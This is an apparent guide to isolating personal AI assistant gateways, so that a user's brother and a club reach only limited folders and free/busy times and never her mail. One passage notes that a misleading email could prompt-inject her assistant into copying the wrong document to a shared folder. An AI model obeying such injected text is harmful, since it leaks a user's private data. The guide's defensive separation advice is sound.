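Dana needs at least two gateways because she wants to keep her mail connected but doesn't want Sam to have access to it. Sam's folder contains their father's medication list, and Dana barely knows the club members, so the members are a third group.

| Who | Gateway | What it can reach | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Private, with her as the only sender | Her mail, calendar, files and a shell | She can't use it in group chats |
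| Sam | A second one, with its own number and operating-system user | One folder, and the times when Dana is busy | He has to use the second number, and she has to put files in the folder |
| Club | None, or a third one with its own number | Club documents only | Dana answers questions herself or maintains another installation |

The second gateway should have no login to Dana's mail. She can create a separate calendar account for the assistant and share only her free and busy times with that account. Sam can then find out that she is busy on Thursday but not that she is seeing a doctor, because his assistant never receives the reason.

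Dana's private assistant should be able to write to the shared folder, and Sam's should only be able to read it. She can say "put the tablet receipt in Sam's folder" from her phone, and he can ask his assistant for it whenever he likes. The folder doesn't solve prompt injection, because a misleading email could still trick her assistant into copying the wrong document there.

She could instead have her private assistant message him the receipt. But if he replied to that number with a question, he would get no answer, because he isn't on the assistant's list. People find this confusing, so Dana should probably save the second number in his phone under a different name.

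As with two agents, somebody has to tell both assistants when a plan changes. Dana could let her assistant read the notes of Sam's assistant, but then messages from Sam, or from anyone who stole his phone, would enter runs that can use her tools.

For Sam, a sensible minimum is a separate operating-system account on Dana's home computer, without administrator rights. She should check from Sam's chat that the assistant can't open a harmless test file in her folder. If she is comfortable with containers, a Fleet cell would add protection, but Fleet was still experimental in July. A second computer costs more and protects her against operating-system faults, which her brother is unlikely to exploit. I'd consider one for the club, where strangers can write to the assistant and she can't tell who has joined.

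Before setting up a third gateway, she should ask whether the club needs an assistant. If members only want to know the date of the picnic, she can answer them herself or pin a message. If they want to search years of minutes, a gateway that contains only the minutes is fairly safe to share. Its worst likely failures are a wrong answer, an embarrassing message or a large bill from the model provider, and she can limit the bill with a spending cap.

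Maintenance is the lasting burden, because every gateway needs updates and OpenClaw changes quickly. Releasebot lists an extended-stable version, 2026.9.37, that adds security and reliability fixes to the September program. Using it would spare Dana some changes to default settings, but according to the notes it came from a maintenance line the project had already retired, so she can't rely on it for long. Someone who enjoys this work can manage two installations, but others may do better with a single private assistant and no guests.

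If Dana won't run a second gateway, she can give Sam a sandboxed agent on the first, with few tools and no access to other sessions. That would stop most accidents and would probably be enough for a brother who doesn't want to read her letters. But she would be relying on settings that OpenClaw doesn't regard as a boundary between people, and her mail login would be on the same gateway.
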